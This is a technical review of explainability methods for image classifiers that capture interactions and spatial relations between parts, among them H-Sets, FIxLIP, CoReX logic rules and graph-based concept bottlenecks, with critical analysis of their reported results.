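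For step 5, take a subset $T$ of the group. Let $\hat a_T$ be the difference between the picture $x$ and the blank baseline $x'$ on the pixels in $T$, with zeros elsewhere, scaled to length one. The subset's contribution is

$$g(T)=\int_0^1 \bigl|\nabla f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\cdot \hat a_T\bigr|\,d\alpha ,$$

and the group's score is the sum of $g(T)$ over 50 to 100 random subsets.

Mehrotra and colleagues present this sum as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, but it lacks the dividend's alternating signs. Suppose the output is $x_1+x_2$ and both pixels go from 0 to 1. The pixels don't interact, so the dividend is 0, but the three non-empty subsets contribute 1, 1 and $\sqrt2$, for a score of about 3.4. Pixels that matter independently can therefore score as high as pixels that interact. Random subsets drawn from 2,000 pixels nearly always contain about 1,000 of them, so the small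 subsets that a dividend would subtract are rarely sampled. The absolute value also hides whether a group raises or lowers the class score.

The Hessian is therefore the only step that tests for interaction, and H-Sets keeps only its positive entries. Pixels that can substitute for each other, such as those of the person and the horse for the classifier that accepts either, tend to have negative entries. Two pixels that reinforce each other can also have a negative entry if one is lighter than the baseline and the other darker.

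### Results on ImageNet and birds

Mehrotra and colleagues tested four convolutional networks on ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Their main measure, ROAD, replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, then records how far the network's performance drops. A larger drop means the network relied more on those pixels.

The H-Sets paper compares its method with several others that look for groups. Archipelago tests combinations of larger image segments. MoXI adds patches one at a time, each time choosing the patch that raises the score most. The context-aware methods CAFO and CASO search for the small set of pixel changes that would most degrade the network's prediction, and CASO also uses the Hessian. The paper also compares H-Sets with Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which score pixels individually.

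| Pictures and network | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | CASO | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
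| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets beat the other group methods in all eight rows, by 0.01 to 0.10. But DeepLift, which ignores interactions, beat H-Sets on two of the ImageNet networks, and H-Sets improved on plain Integrated Gradients by only 0.02 to 0.05 on the bird images. CAFO and CASO, which differ only in the Hessian term, had the same score to two decimals in every row. ROAD measures whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction, which they can do without interacting.

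The ablations suggest that much of the quality comes from how the seeds are chosen. When Mehrotra and colleagues chose seeds at random within SAM's masks, the score fell by 0.04 to 0.09 on ImageNet and by 0.03 to 0.15 on birds. For three of the four bird networks, the reduced score was below that of plain Integrated Gradients. The Hessian threshold hardly mattered. On one network, the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold went from 0.1 to 0.8. A single group did almost as well as five on ImageNet, and groups of 250 pixels did slightly better than groups of 2,000.

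Segmentation helped in some cases. Without it, the score on birds fell by 0.04 to 0.09 for three networks and rose by 0.02 for the fourth. On ImageNet, only the ResNet's score changed much, falling from 0.26 to 0.18. QuickShift, an older segmentation method, matched SAM on the other three ImageNet networks.

The maps from H-Sets were also very sparse, with Gini indices of 0.89 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that a single pixel has all the credit. This is partly by design, since five groups of 2,000 can cover only a small part of a picture. A second faithfulness measure is the correlation between the credit of randomly chosen pixels and the effect of removing them. H-Sets scored below 0.04 on four of the eight tests and between 0.12 and 0.25 on the rest.

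H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds to explain each ImageNet picture, compared with 10 to 21 for MoXI and a quarter of a second or less for Integrated Gradients. H-Sets is fast enough for studying a few hundred pictures. The larger obstacle is that it requires access to the network's gradients and does not yet work on vision transformers.

### Can H-Sets link two separate objects?

The published H-Sets algorithm uses SAM's masks only to choose seeds. It then adds any pixel in the picture whose Hessian entry passes the threshold, so a group that starts on the person can spread to the horse. This differs from the description by Mehrotra and colleagues, who write that SAM makes merging happen preferentially within one region. If it did, H-Sets would tend to put the person and the horse into different groups and lose the interaction between them, which is the one that matters for "riding".

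It is unknown whether this happens in practice, because the experiments did not measure how often a group crossed from one object to another, and most pictures in both collections have one main object. Crossings may well be rare, because neighbouring pixels pass through the same filters in a convolutional network and so probably have the largest Hessian entries. A group could then reach its limit of 2,000 before it extended beyond the person.

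Another weakness of the Hessian is that it describes the effect of tiny changes to the picture, while removing a horse is a large change. If the classifier is already so sure of "riding" that small changes make no difference, the Hessian's entries shrink towards zero. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore don't use the Hessian to score groups, but an interaction that the Hessian misses is never scored.

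The H-Sets paper includes a check that SAM does not hide shortcuts. It trained a digit classifier on pictures with a decoy patch that gave away the answer, and H-Sets highlighted the patch. But the classifier could get the answer from the patch alone, without combining it with anything else. A better test for relations would use a classifier whose prediction depends on two objects that are apart in the image. Researchers could then count how many groups include pixels from both.

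### Scoring pairs of patches and words

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, do give every pair its own number. They study CLIP and its relatives, which turn a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and score how similar the lists are. The players are the patches of the picture and the words of the caption. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random patches and words, records the similarity each time, and fits the formula

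$$\hat v(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

to the results by least squares, where $M$ is the set of visible patches and words. With only a person and a horse, the fit is exact and $e_{ij}$ is the dividend of 3. With more players, the pair terms also absorb part of what larger groups contribute.

As in the weighted Banzhaf value, each player stays visible with a chosen probability $p$. Choosing $p$ gives some control over how unnatural the inputs are, since at $p=0.7$ most of the picture and caption remains. In tests that removed up to half of the input, explanations fitted at $p=0.7$ were more faithful than those fitted at lower values of $p$.

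In one of their examples, the caption described a doll hanging between two parking meters. The pair scores showed that the strongest interaction was between "doll" and a patch of the picture with the printed word "dollar". A heatmap could have highlighted both without showing that they were connected.

To measure this advantage, Baniecki and colleagues put four ImageNet photographs in a grid and gave the model a caption that named one to four of the objects. They then scored how much of the explanation connected each word to the right photograph. Random guessing would score 0.25. As the caption grew from one object to four, the score for Shapley values fell from 0.70 to 0.37, because a single map cannot show which word goes with which object. The score for FIxLIP at $p=0.7$ stayed between 0.81 and 0.85. The score for XCLIP, a gradient method that scores only pairs of a patch and a word, rose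 from 0.73 to 0.92.

This tests whether the explanation links the word "banana" to a banana. It doesn't test arrangement, so a model that ignored the layout of the grid could pass. For the caption "a person on a horse", the relevant interaction would involve three parts, the word "on", a patch of the person and a patch of the horse, but FIxLIP only covers interactions between pairs. With the 196 patches of a common version of CLIP and a caption of 30 words or word pieces, there are 25,425 pairs and about 1.9 million triples.

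Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, use less computation. They start from an existing heatmap method and measure how much the credit of one player changes when another becomes visible, averaged over what else is visible. For CLIP they treat only the words as players, so they can compute the averages exactly with about as much computation as the original heatmaps. On the same kind of grid with four objects, this raised one gradient method's score from 0.25, the level of chance, to 0.84. They also score pairs of words, such as "black" and "dog", against a patch, which is a step towards triples.

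Their scores have a direction, since the effect of $j$ on $i$ can differ from the effect of $i$ on $j$. This asymmetry comes from the mathematics of the heatmap method and doesn't distinguish a person on a horse from a horse on a person. For the function $x_1+x_1x_2^2$, one gradient method splits the interaction term $x_1x_2^2$ into one third and two thirds because $x_2$ is squared, while a version based on Shapley values splits it evenly.

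### How much of the picture has to be visible

The joint effect of two regions can change with what surrounds them. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured this by calculating

$$\Delta(i,j,S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

and averaging it over all sets $S$ of $m$ other regions. They call $m$ the order of the interaction. The word here means how much of the surroundings is visible, and the group always has two members. At order zero, the result is the pair's Harsanyi dividend.

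In convolutional networks, vision transformers, and models of text, tables and 3D shapes, the average interaction was strong when less than about 10% or more than about 90% of the input was visible, and weak in between. This pattern appeared by the tenth round of training and lasted until training ended.

Deng and colleagues explain this by the number of possible surroundings. With ten regions, a pair has one empty surrounding but 70 surroundings of four regions. They show that training signals from different surroundings largely cancel if they point in unrelated directions, so the network learns little about the average at middle orders. To match the measured curves, however, Deng and colleagues had to assume far fewer regions than the inputs had.

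Part of the dip could come from the measure, because positive and negative effects cancel when averaged. If a pair's joint effect is +2 in 50% of the half-visible pictures and −2 in the rest, the average is zero even though the network combines the two regions every time. The result is therefore good evidence that networks have few *consistent* interactions at middle orders, but weaker evidence that they have few interactions of any kind at those orders.

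They also trained networks to favour interactions of particular orders and compared hiding random parts of a picture with hiding only the edges of the picture, which kept the central object in one piece. Networks biased towards high orders did much better when the centre was intact, while those biased towards low orders did about equally well either way or better with random hiding. Deng and colleagues conclude that high-order interactions carry an object's overall structure. The data fit this conclusion, but hiding the edges also leaves more of the object visible, so the difference can't be attributed to the use of spatial layout alone.

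At $p=0.5$, nearly every masked input in FIxLIP has 40 to 60% of its patches and words visible. If these findings also hold for CLIP, the pair scores come from the range where consistent interactions are weakest. Raising $p$ to 0.95 would keep the masked images close to real ones, but only one in 400 inputs would hide both members of a given pair, so the estimates would need many more samples.

### Using whole objects as the players

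*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) notes that scoring all pairs of patches and words quickly takes too much computation, so researchers have to use coarser features or consider fewer pairs. FIxLIP used about two million similarity scores per picture and caption. CLIP processes the two separately, so it only had to process 2,000 masked pictures and 1,000 masked captions to score two million combinations. A model that mixes picture and text from the start would have to process each combination separately.

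Coarser players are better for studying relations, because relations hold between objects. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* describes a broader shift from pixels to meaningful regions, including ones outlined by SAM. For a picture with four objects, 16 masked versions are enough to calculate every dividend exactly, even with a closed model, as long as it returns scores.

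The dividend also depends on the type of score. Suppose a classifier's raw scores are −4 for the blank picture, −2 for the person or the horse alone, and 0 for both. These scores are additive, so the dividend is zero. The usual logistic formula converts them to probabilities of 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which give a dividend of 0.28. This interaction comes entirely from the conversion. When a closed model provides only probabilities, converting them back to log-odds before computing the dividend avoids the problem.

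Masking can also distort the scores when objects touch. If researchers cover the horse under a rider with grey, the horse's outline and the rider's posture still indicate a horse. The score for the "person alone" may therefore be too high and the joint part too low. Inpainting can remove the outline but not the posture. Repeating the calculation with several kinds of filler would at least show how much the result depends on the outline.

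None of these methods identifies the relation between the regions. The dividend is a single number for the unordered pair of person and horse. If it falls from 3 to 0.5 when the person gets off, arrangement matters, but several things changed at once. The person is no longer above the horse, no longer sitting, and perhaps no longer touching it. Finding out which of these the classifier used requires either edits that change one relation at a time or an explanation that uses words such as "on" and "above".

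## CoReX: logic rules over parts and their positions

CoReX, the "concept- and relation-based explainer" of Finzel and colleagues, describes how a convolutional network tells two similar classes apart. It finds the internal features that contributed to the network's predictions, locates each one in the picture, and searches for rules about parts and their positions that reproduce the network's labels. For teapots and vases, which can share the same parts, it can produce a rule such as "the spout is right of the handle".

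### From filters to regions

A convolutional network slides many small pattern detectors, or filters, over a picture. Filters in early layers respond to edges and colours, and those in late layers to parts of objects. CoReX uses only the last convolutional layer and treats each of its filters as one concept. This layer has 512 filters in VGG16, the network that Finzel and colleagues trained on teapots and vases.

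To find out which filters mattered, CoReX uses concept relevance propagation. This method starts from the score for "teapot" and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that produced it. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds unit $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, its share is

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

For example, if a unit has 6 points of relevance and the two units below it contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2 points. Repeating this layer by layer down to the pixels gives one heatmap for the whole class. Concept relevance propagation instead makes one heatmap per filter, by setting the relevance of every other filter in the layer to zero before continuing downwards. A filter's total relevance can be negative, which means it counted against "teapot".

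CoReX drops the filters whose relevance is below a threshold, draws polygons around the regions that the remaining filters highlight, and compares the polygons in pairs. For each pair, it records which polygon is higher or further left, which of eight compass directions leads from one to the other, whether they touch or overlap, whether one contains the other, and whether they are close together. It can also record that one part lies between two others. This is useful for teapots, because "the lid is between the handle and the spout" is true whichever way the teapot points, while "the spout is right of the handle" is true only if it points to the right.

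People name the filters. CoReX can show them the pictures in which a filter had the most relevance, and if the highlighted part is always a spout, they call the filter "spout". This works well only if each filter responds to one thing. *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains* (Rabold, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the same group at the University of Bamberg, describes earlier experiments in which concepts were spread over several filters.

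### Learning a rule from examples

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that produces readable rules. Given positive examples, negative examples and facts about each one, it looks for rules that, together with the facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In CoReX, the positive examples are the pictures that the network labels "teapot", including any vases it mislabels, because the rules are meant to describe the network.

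Here is an invented set of five pictures:

| Picture | Network's label | Parts | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Teapot | Handle, spout, flowers | Spout right of handle |
| B | Teapot | Handle, spout, lid | Spout right of handle, lid above spout |
| C | Teapot | Handle, spout, lid | Spout left of handle, lid above spout |
| D | Vase | Handle, spout, flowers | Spout left of handle |
| E | Vase | Handle, flowers | None |

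Aleph, the rule learner that CoReX mainly uses, picks one positive example, say A, and writes the most specific rule that fits it: a picture is a teapot if it has a handle, a spout and flowers, and the spout is right of the handle. It then tries rules with fewer conditions. By default, it scores each rule by the number of positive examples the rule covers minus the number of negative ones.

| Condition | Teapots covered | Vases covered | Score |
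|---|---|---|---|
| Has a handle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Has a spout | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Has flowers | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Spout right of handle | 2 | 0 | 2 |

"Has a spout" ties for the best score but covers a vase, so Aleph keeps "spout right of handle". CoReX writes this rule as

`is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `pos` means that the part counted in favour of the class.

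Aleph then removes pictures A and B, which the rule covers, and starts again from C. Both "has a lid" and "lid above spout" cover C but neither vase, so the examples give no reason to prefer either. Preferring shorter rules doesn't help, because CoReX writes each as a single condition. A relation can hold only if both parts are present, so to show that the arrangement matters, the examples must include pictures with the same parts arranged differently. Picture D does this for the first rule, but no picture does it for the lid and spout.

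### How well the rules imitate the network

CoReX grew out of earlier work at Bamberg. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) created the Picasso data, a set of artificial faces. They painted over the eyes, nose and mouth in photographs of faces and pasted features from other photographs into the same four places, in either the correct or a shuffled arrangement. Every picture contains the same parts, so a classifier has to use their positions to tell the two kinds apart.

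Rabold and colleagues trained detectors for eyes, noses and mouths on pictures in which each part was already outlined. They learned rules from the 100 pictures on which the network was least certain, then tested them on 1,998 pictures that included those 100. For each of three networks, a single rule reproduced between 99.05% and 99.75% of the network's labels. Even if every mismatch were among the pictures not used to learn the rules, agreement on those pictures would still be about 99%. For two of the networks, the rule was that the nose is above the mouth and something else is above the nose.

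Finzel and colleagues report similar fidelity for CoReX, between 0.986 and 1.000, where fidelity is the share of pictures on which the rules and the network agree. But they measured it on the same pictures from which Aleph had learned the rules. The "test" pictures were new to the network, but Aleph learned a fresh set of rules from them too. For teapots and vases, a fidelity of 0.997 means the rules fitted 330 of the 331 pictures they came from. The exception was a teapot whose spout fell below the relevance threshold.

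A close fit to 331 pictures is weak evidence when Aleph has so many conditions to choose from. In the teapot experiment, 498 filters passed the threshold, forming about 124,000 pairs. CoReX has more than twenty relations for each pair, so there are millions of possible conditions. In an experiment on photographs of women and men, Finzel and colleagues found a rule that used an artefact at the edge of a picture. When they forbade it, Aleph found other rules that matched the network equally well, except on one odd picture. They present this as a way to correct an explanation, but it also shows why fidelity alone can't identify the right rules.

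The rules for the Picasso faces look especially fragmented. One rule covered nearly all the correct faces when the parts were named, but with CoReX's filters the best rule from the training pictures covered 44 of the 257 pictures the network labelled as correct faces. With a limit of 30 minutes per run, Popper, another rule learner, reached a fidelity of only 0.85 to 0.89 on these faces. On teapots, Popper matched all 331 labels using only three filters.

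Even high fidelity on new pictures would not show whether the Picasso networks relied on relations between parts or only on each part's position. The networks were more than 99% accurate, so any correct description of a face would match nearly all their labels. Two interchangeable eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill the four places in 12 ways, only one of which is correct. "The nose is above the mouth and something is above the nose" describes only that arrangement. "The nose is in the middle place and the mouth is in the bottom one" does too, but it uses only positions. VGG16 could learn this second description because its final layers have a separate weight for every filter at every position. Moving the whole face within the frame would help to show which description a network follows, since this changes each part's position but keeps the relations.

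### What masking the filters shows

Finzel and colleagues also tested whether the network needs the filters named in the rules. They set the irrelevant filters (those below the threshold) to zero and measured the network's F1 score, then set the rule filters to zero as well and measured it again.

| Pictures | Fidelity of rules | Filters in rules | F1 without irrelevant filters | F1 without irrelevant and rule filters |
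|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso faces, training | 0.986 | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Picasso faces, test | 0.998 | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women against men, training | 1.000 | 10 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Women against men, test | 0.998 | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots against vases | 0.997 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tissue slides, training | 1.000 | 6 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Tissue slides, test | 0.998 | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

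On the Picasso faces, the network stopped working. If half of the pictures are correct faces, a classifier that labels every picture a correct face would have an F1 of 0.667, which is close to the test result of 0.669. The gap between 0.299 and 0.669 may therefore reflect only which label the damaged network assigns more often.

Masking had no effect on teapots, although Finzel and colleagues had named some of the rule filters "handle", "spout" and "lid". Other filters may also respond to these parts. The test was also easy, since the F1 of 1.000 is the network's score on its 231 training pictures. It scored 0.92 on the 100 others. Changes in the network's confidence might have shown an effect that F1 missed.

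The large drop on the Picasso faces may partly come from masking more filters (44 and 31, compared with 6 to 10 in the other rows). More importantly, masking a filter, like masking a region of the picture, only removes a part, so it can't test the effect of the part's position. The way the pictures were made already implies that the Picasso network must use positions, and the masking result is no further evidence of this.

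In the tissue experiment, the network cannot have used the relations in the rules. The rule with the widest coverage classifies a slide as cancerous if filter 1097 is to the bottom right of filter 247, and it covers 213 of the 250 cancerous training slides. But the network was a ResNet-50, which averages each last-layer filter over the whole picture and then adds up the weighted averages. The averaging removes the information about where each filter responded, so the filters' relative position can't affect the score. Earlier layers could still detect an arrangement and pass it on through the strength of a single filter, but a rule about the positions of two last-layer filters would not describe that. The rules nevertheless matched the network on every training slide. The rule with the second-widest coverage contains no relation and requires only that filter 110 be present.

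Finzel and colleagues give several reasons for concluding that the arrangement of parts contributes to the networks' performance. They chose pairs of classes likely to share parts but differ in arrangement, and the networks usually did worse without the filters that appear in the rules. The filters in the main rules also tended to be among the most relevant. A few ranked low, and Finzel and colleagues interpret these as supporting filters that matter through their relation to a more important one.

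That is possible, but a relational condition always needs a second filter, and Aleph can use any filter whose position happens to fit. One rule for "female" was that the eyes are above a smiling mouth. Eyes are above the mouth in every upright face, so only the smile helps separate the two classes.

Several simple controls would make the evidence much stronger. Researchers could use Aleph to learn rules from the same filters without positions, then compare both kinds of rules on new pictures. If the rules without positions did equally well, the relations would be unnecessary for predicting the network's output. Masking the same number of randomly chosen relevant filters would show whether the filters in the rules matter more to the network than other relevant filters. The most direct control is to move the parts in a picture and check whether the network's label changes as the rules predict.

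Rabold describes an earlier Bamberg method, LIME-Aleph, that already included a version of this last control. It finds the important parts of one picture, swaps two of them, and runs the classifier again. The new label determines whether the altered picture becomes a positive or a negative example for Aleph. On small pictures made of coloured tiles, the method recovered the rule "green is left of blue". It did less well on "towers", which have a blue tile at the bottom and a green and a cyan tile above it in either order. One run found only that a cyan tile sits on something, and another found only that a cyan tile is somewhere above a blue one. Swapping tiles is also far easier than swapping parts of a photographed object, such as the spout and handle of a teapot.

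### What the bird experts preferred

To test whether CoReX's explanations are useful, Finzel and colleagues asked four people with experience in birdwatching or bird photography to rank explanations of a network's classifications. The network separated two groups of similar sparrows and two groups of similar blackbirds. For each bird, the raters ranked a heatmap, a verbal rule, the two combined, and an official description of the species. The study had 64 items, half for sparrows and half for blackbirds. If each explanation counts as one item, the raters ranked only 16 sets of four.

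Raters ranked the combined explanations and the official descriptions above heatmaps or rules alone. Finzel and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.70 for sparrows, 0.18 for blackbirds and 0.44 overall. They take this as evidence that the ratings were not due to chance. The evidence is convincing for sparrows, but the raters barely agreed about blackbirds.

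The high ranks for the official descriptions are a problem for the study because those descriptions contain no information about the network. The raters probably judged how well each explanation described the bird rather than how well it explained the classifier. The combined explanation included both the heatmap and the rule, so its advantage over either one is unsurprising. A better test of usefulness would ask the experts to predict the network's labels for new birds, including ones it mislabels.

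Rabold reports an earlier survey that gives some support for combining rules with pictures. Participants rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well different explanations helped them understand a concept. For family relations such as "grandfather", a verbal rule scored 4.97 and an example 4.52. For drawings of arches made of blocks, the example scored higher, at 4.70 compared with 4.45 for the rule. To learn what does not count as an arch, participants found it most helpful to see a near miss, a structure that fails to be an arch because of a small difference. These ratings concern learning a concept, but they suggest that a picture with one relation changed could work well alongside a rule.

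### Rules that vision-language models write for themselves

A vision-language model can write rules for its own classifications without filters, polygons or a rule learner. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, using photographs of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. Each prompt gave the model one or five labelled examples of two to four classes and asked it to classify a new picture. The models gave either a label alone or a label with one of four kinds of explanation. The most formal kind used description logic, a restricted form of logic that computers can check.

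Another model, a version of GPT-5, rated the explanations from 1 to 5:

| Explanation requested | Accuracy (%) | Specific to the picture | Separates the classes | Logically coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | | | |
| Free text | 93.6 | 3.73 | 3.69 | 4.84 |
| List of features | 93.1 | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.89 |
| If–then rules | 92.3 | 4.14 | 3.91 | 4.72 |
| Description logic | 90.1 | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.97 |

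Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone, but most of the drop in accuracy comes from one small model. Qwen3 VL 8B's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 83.0% when it had to write description logic. The other three models' average fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%, and one of them improved slightly. Newer and larger models would probably lose less.

These explanations also contain little information about relations, because the prompt offered only one kind of link, "hasVisualFeature", which connects a picture to a feature. A model could write that a teapot has a handle and a spout, but it couldn't link the spout to the handle. This is a limit of the prompt, since description logic can express such links. A model could call a feature "spout right of handle", but a computer would treat this as a single name with no parts.

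The ratings do not test faithfulness either. The rating model compared the explanation with the picture, and a model can describe a picture accurately while basing its label on something else. CoReX at least starts from features that contributed to the score and compares its rules with the network's labels. Another program could make the same comparison here by applying a model's rules to new pictures and counting how often they give the model's label. Ordinary if–then rules with words for positions would be a better starting point than description logic, since they received the highest ratings for being specific and for separating the classes.

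### Transformers, many classes and unnamed filters

Finzel et al. and Rabold et al. tested their methods only on convolutional networks, where each position in a filter's output corresponds to an area of the picture. Vision transformers have no such filters after their first step, and information from the whole picture can reach every position. To explain them, CoReX would need different internal features and a reliable way to trace those features back to regions. Taking the parts from a separate object detector would avoid this and work for closed models, but the rules would then be about parts that the model may not represent.

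A large number of classes is another obstacle. CoReX explains one class in contrast to another, and a classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs. Contrasting each class with all the others would need only one set of rules per class, but "has a spout" might be enough to separate teapots from nearly all other pictures, and the relation would disappear from the explanation. CoReX suits cases where researchers already know which two classes the network confuses.

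A person has to name the filters. This is manageable for ten filters, but naming the 44 in the rules for the Picasso faces would take much longer, and some may not match any single word. To save time, Rabold proposes that a user name the ten most important patches in each of four pictures and that software then look for similar patches in other pictures. In a test on cats, training the software on these names raised the average similarity between the best matching patch and the named concept from 0.31 to 0.35 for eyes and from 0.33 to 0.34 for ears. These gains are small, and similarity alone doesn't show that the patches contain eyes or ears.

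CoReX is practical today as a source of hypotheses about a convolutional network and one pair of classes. Researchers can use a rule such as "the spout is right of the handle" to decide which parts to move in a picture and predict what should happen to the label. Until they run that test, the rule only describes the network's outputs. Researchers can also try to avoid this limitation by building a classifier that predicts from a graph of concepts.

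## Classifiers built to predict from a graph of concepts

Rules fitted to a finished network, as in CoReX, can match every output and still describe something the network doesn't compute. A concept bottleneck avoids this because it predicts only from its concept scores, which makes the explanation part of the calculation. Users can also correct the scores, which researchers call an intervention. If the model wrongly detects a black crown on a bird, a user can set that score to zero and check whether the predicted species changes.

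### What one score per concept leaves out

Pictures of a bicycle and a unicycle both show a wheel, so a bottleneck with a single yes-or-no concept for "wheel" gives them the same score. As with the person and the horse, it also can't distinguish a cup on a table from a cup under one. Adding concepts such as "two wheels" and "cup on table" soon makes the list unmanageable. With 100 kinds of object and ten relations, there are 99,000 combinations of a relation and two different kinds in a given order, and most of them would have few training pictures or none.

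*Object Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) scores concepts for each detected object as well as for the whole image. In one example, the image-level scores include "pelican", and the object-level scores show that there are two. This solves the counting problem, but a list of objects still leaves out how they are arranged.

A score that can take any value between 0 and 1 could carry some of the missing information. The model might learn to give "wheel" a score of 0.8 for one wheel and 0.95 for two, and the final layer could use the difference. The score would then represent more than the concept it is named after. This problem, called leakage, also affects graph-based bottlenecks.

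### How G-CBM predicts from concept nodes

G-CBM, the graph-based bottleneck of Hossain and colleagues, needs no list of concepts and no concept labels. It works in five steps:

1. The software cuts the training images into overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels and passes each patch separately through a frozen, pre-trained network such as ResNet-50. This gives a list of activations $g(X_j)$ for each patch $X_j$.
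2. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for a few patterns that can rebuild all these lists. It approximates the table of activations $A$ by $SC^\top$, where each column of $C$ is a pattern and $S$ records how much of each pattern a patch contains. Neither may contain negative numbers, so patterns can only add up, and they tend to correspond to parts. Each pattern becomes a concept. Hossain and colleagues use between 6 and 16 of them.
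3. For a new image, the software finds the non-negative weights $s_{jv}$ that best rebuild each patch $j$ from the concepts $v$. It sets weights below a threshold $\tau$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.
4. Each concept becomes a node of a graph. With $n$ patches and thresholded weights $\tilde s_{jv}$, the node's features are
$$h_v=\mathrm{GELU}\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde s_{jv}\,g(X_j)\Bigr),$$
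where GELU is a smooth function that damps negative values.
5. A graph attention network connects every node to every other. It replaces each node's features with a weighted average of all the nodes' transformed features, and the weights, called attention, depend on the features themselves. The model then averages the nodes and predicts the label.

Suppose four patches have "wheel" weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and the threshold is 0.2. The node combines only the first two patches. A second wheel therefore changes the node, whereas it would not change a yes-or-no score. The count is only approximate because neighbouring patches overlap by half, so one wheel can fall into several of them, and a large wheel may look much like two small ones.

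For each prediction, G-CBM lists the concepts that passed the threshold, marks the patches they came from, and ranks the concepts by how strongly small changes in each one's node affect the predicted label's probability. People name the concepts afterwards by looking at typical patches. For one picture of an ambulance, the top-ranked concept covered the vehicle's chevron markings.

### Results on vehicles and skin lesions

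Hossain and colleagues tested G-CBM on four sets of pictures. The "ImageNet" set has 2,943 pictures from only two ImageNet classes, ambulances and recreational vehicles. The other three sets (HAM10000, PH2 and Derm7pt) contain close-up photographs of skin, which the model sorts into melanomas and harmless moles. The measure is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random melanoma above a random mole. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

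| Pictures | ResNet-50 alone | G-CBM on ResNet-50 | G-CBM with a plain network instead of graph attention | MobileNet-V2 alone | G-CBM on MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.891 | 0.923 | 0.856 | 0.912 | 0.892 |
| PH2 | 0.903 | 0.960 | 0.897 | 0.943 | 0.913 |
| Derm7pt | 0.828 | 0.868 | 0.810 | 0.901 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet (two classes) | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.977 | 0.980 | 0.956 |

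Hossain and colleagues emphasise G-CBM's average relative gain of 3.7% with ResNet-50. The same calculation gives losses of 0.2% with DenseNet-201 and 3.9% with MobileNet-V2, the other two networks they tested, so the gain depends on the starting network. They also chose the patch size after comparing results on the test images, which probably inflates G-CBM's results a little.

The evidence that a few concepts are enough is better on HAM10000, which has about 7,000 pictures, than on PH2, which has 200. On HAM10000, an average of 3.8 of 9 concepts were active. On PH2, the AUC was 0.96 with an average of only 2 of 10 concepts active, but only about 30 pictures were for testing, and the gain over the plain ResNet-50 was smaller than the standard deviation of the ResNet-50's AUC between runs (0.096).

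"Two concepts" is also less simple than it sounds, because each node holds a list of activations. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so two active nodes can pass on about 4,000 numbers, compared with two bits for two yes-or-no concepts.

To check the ranking of concepts, Hossain and colleagues set the nodes' features to zero one after another, starting with the most important, and recorded the effect on the model's output. They then started with all features at zero and restored them in the same order. They also repeated both tests with the nodes in random order. Averaged over the steps, the output was 10 to 16 points lower than with random order when they zeroed the important nodes first, and 5 to 10 points higher when they restored the important nodes first.

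The ranking is therefore better than chance, but the control is weak where few nodes are active. On PH2, a random order will mostly delete nodes that are already empty. Shuffling only the active nodes would be a harder test.

### The links in G-CBM are not relations in the image

G-CBM can't represent "cup on table" as a link between a cup node and a table node, because the nodes contain no positions. The network processes each patch separately, and step 4 adds up the results without recording where each patch came from. If two images consisted of the same patches in different places, G-CBM would give them the same score. It can detect an arrangement only if both objects fit into one patch, and it then represents the arrangement in a node's features rather than as a link.

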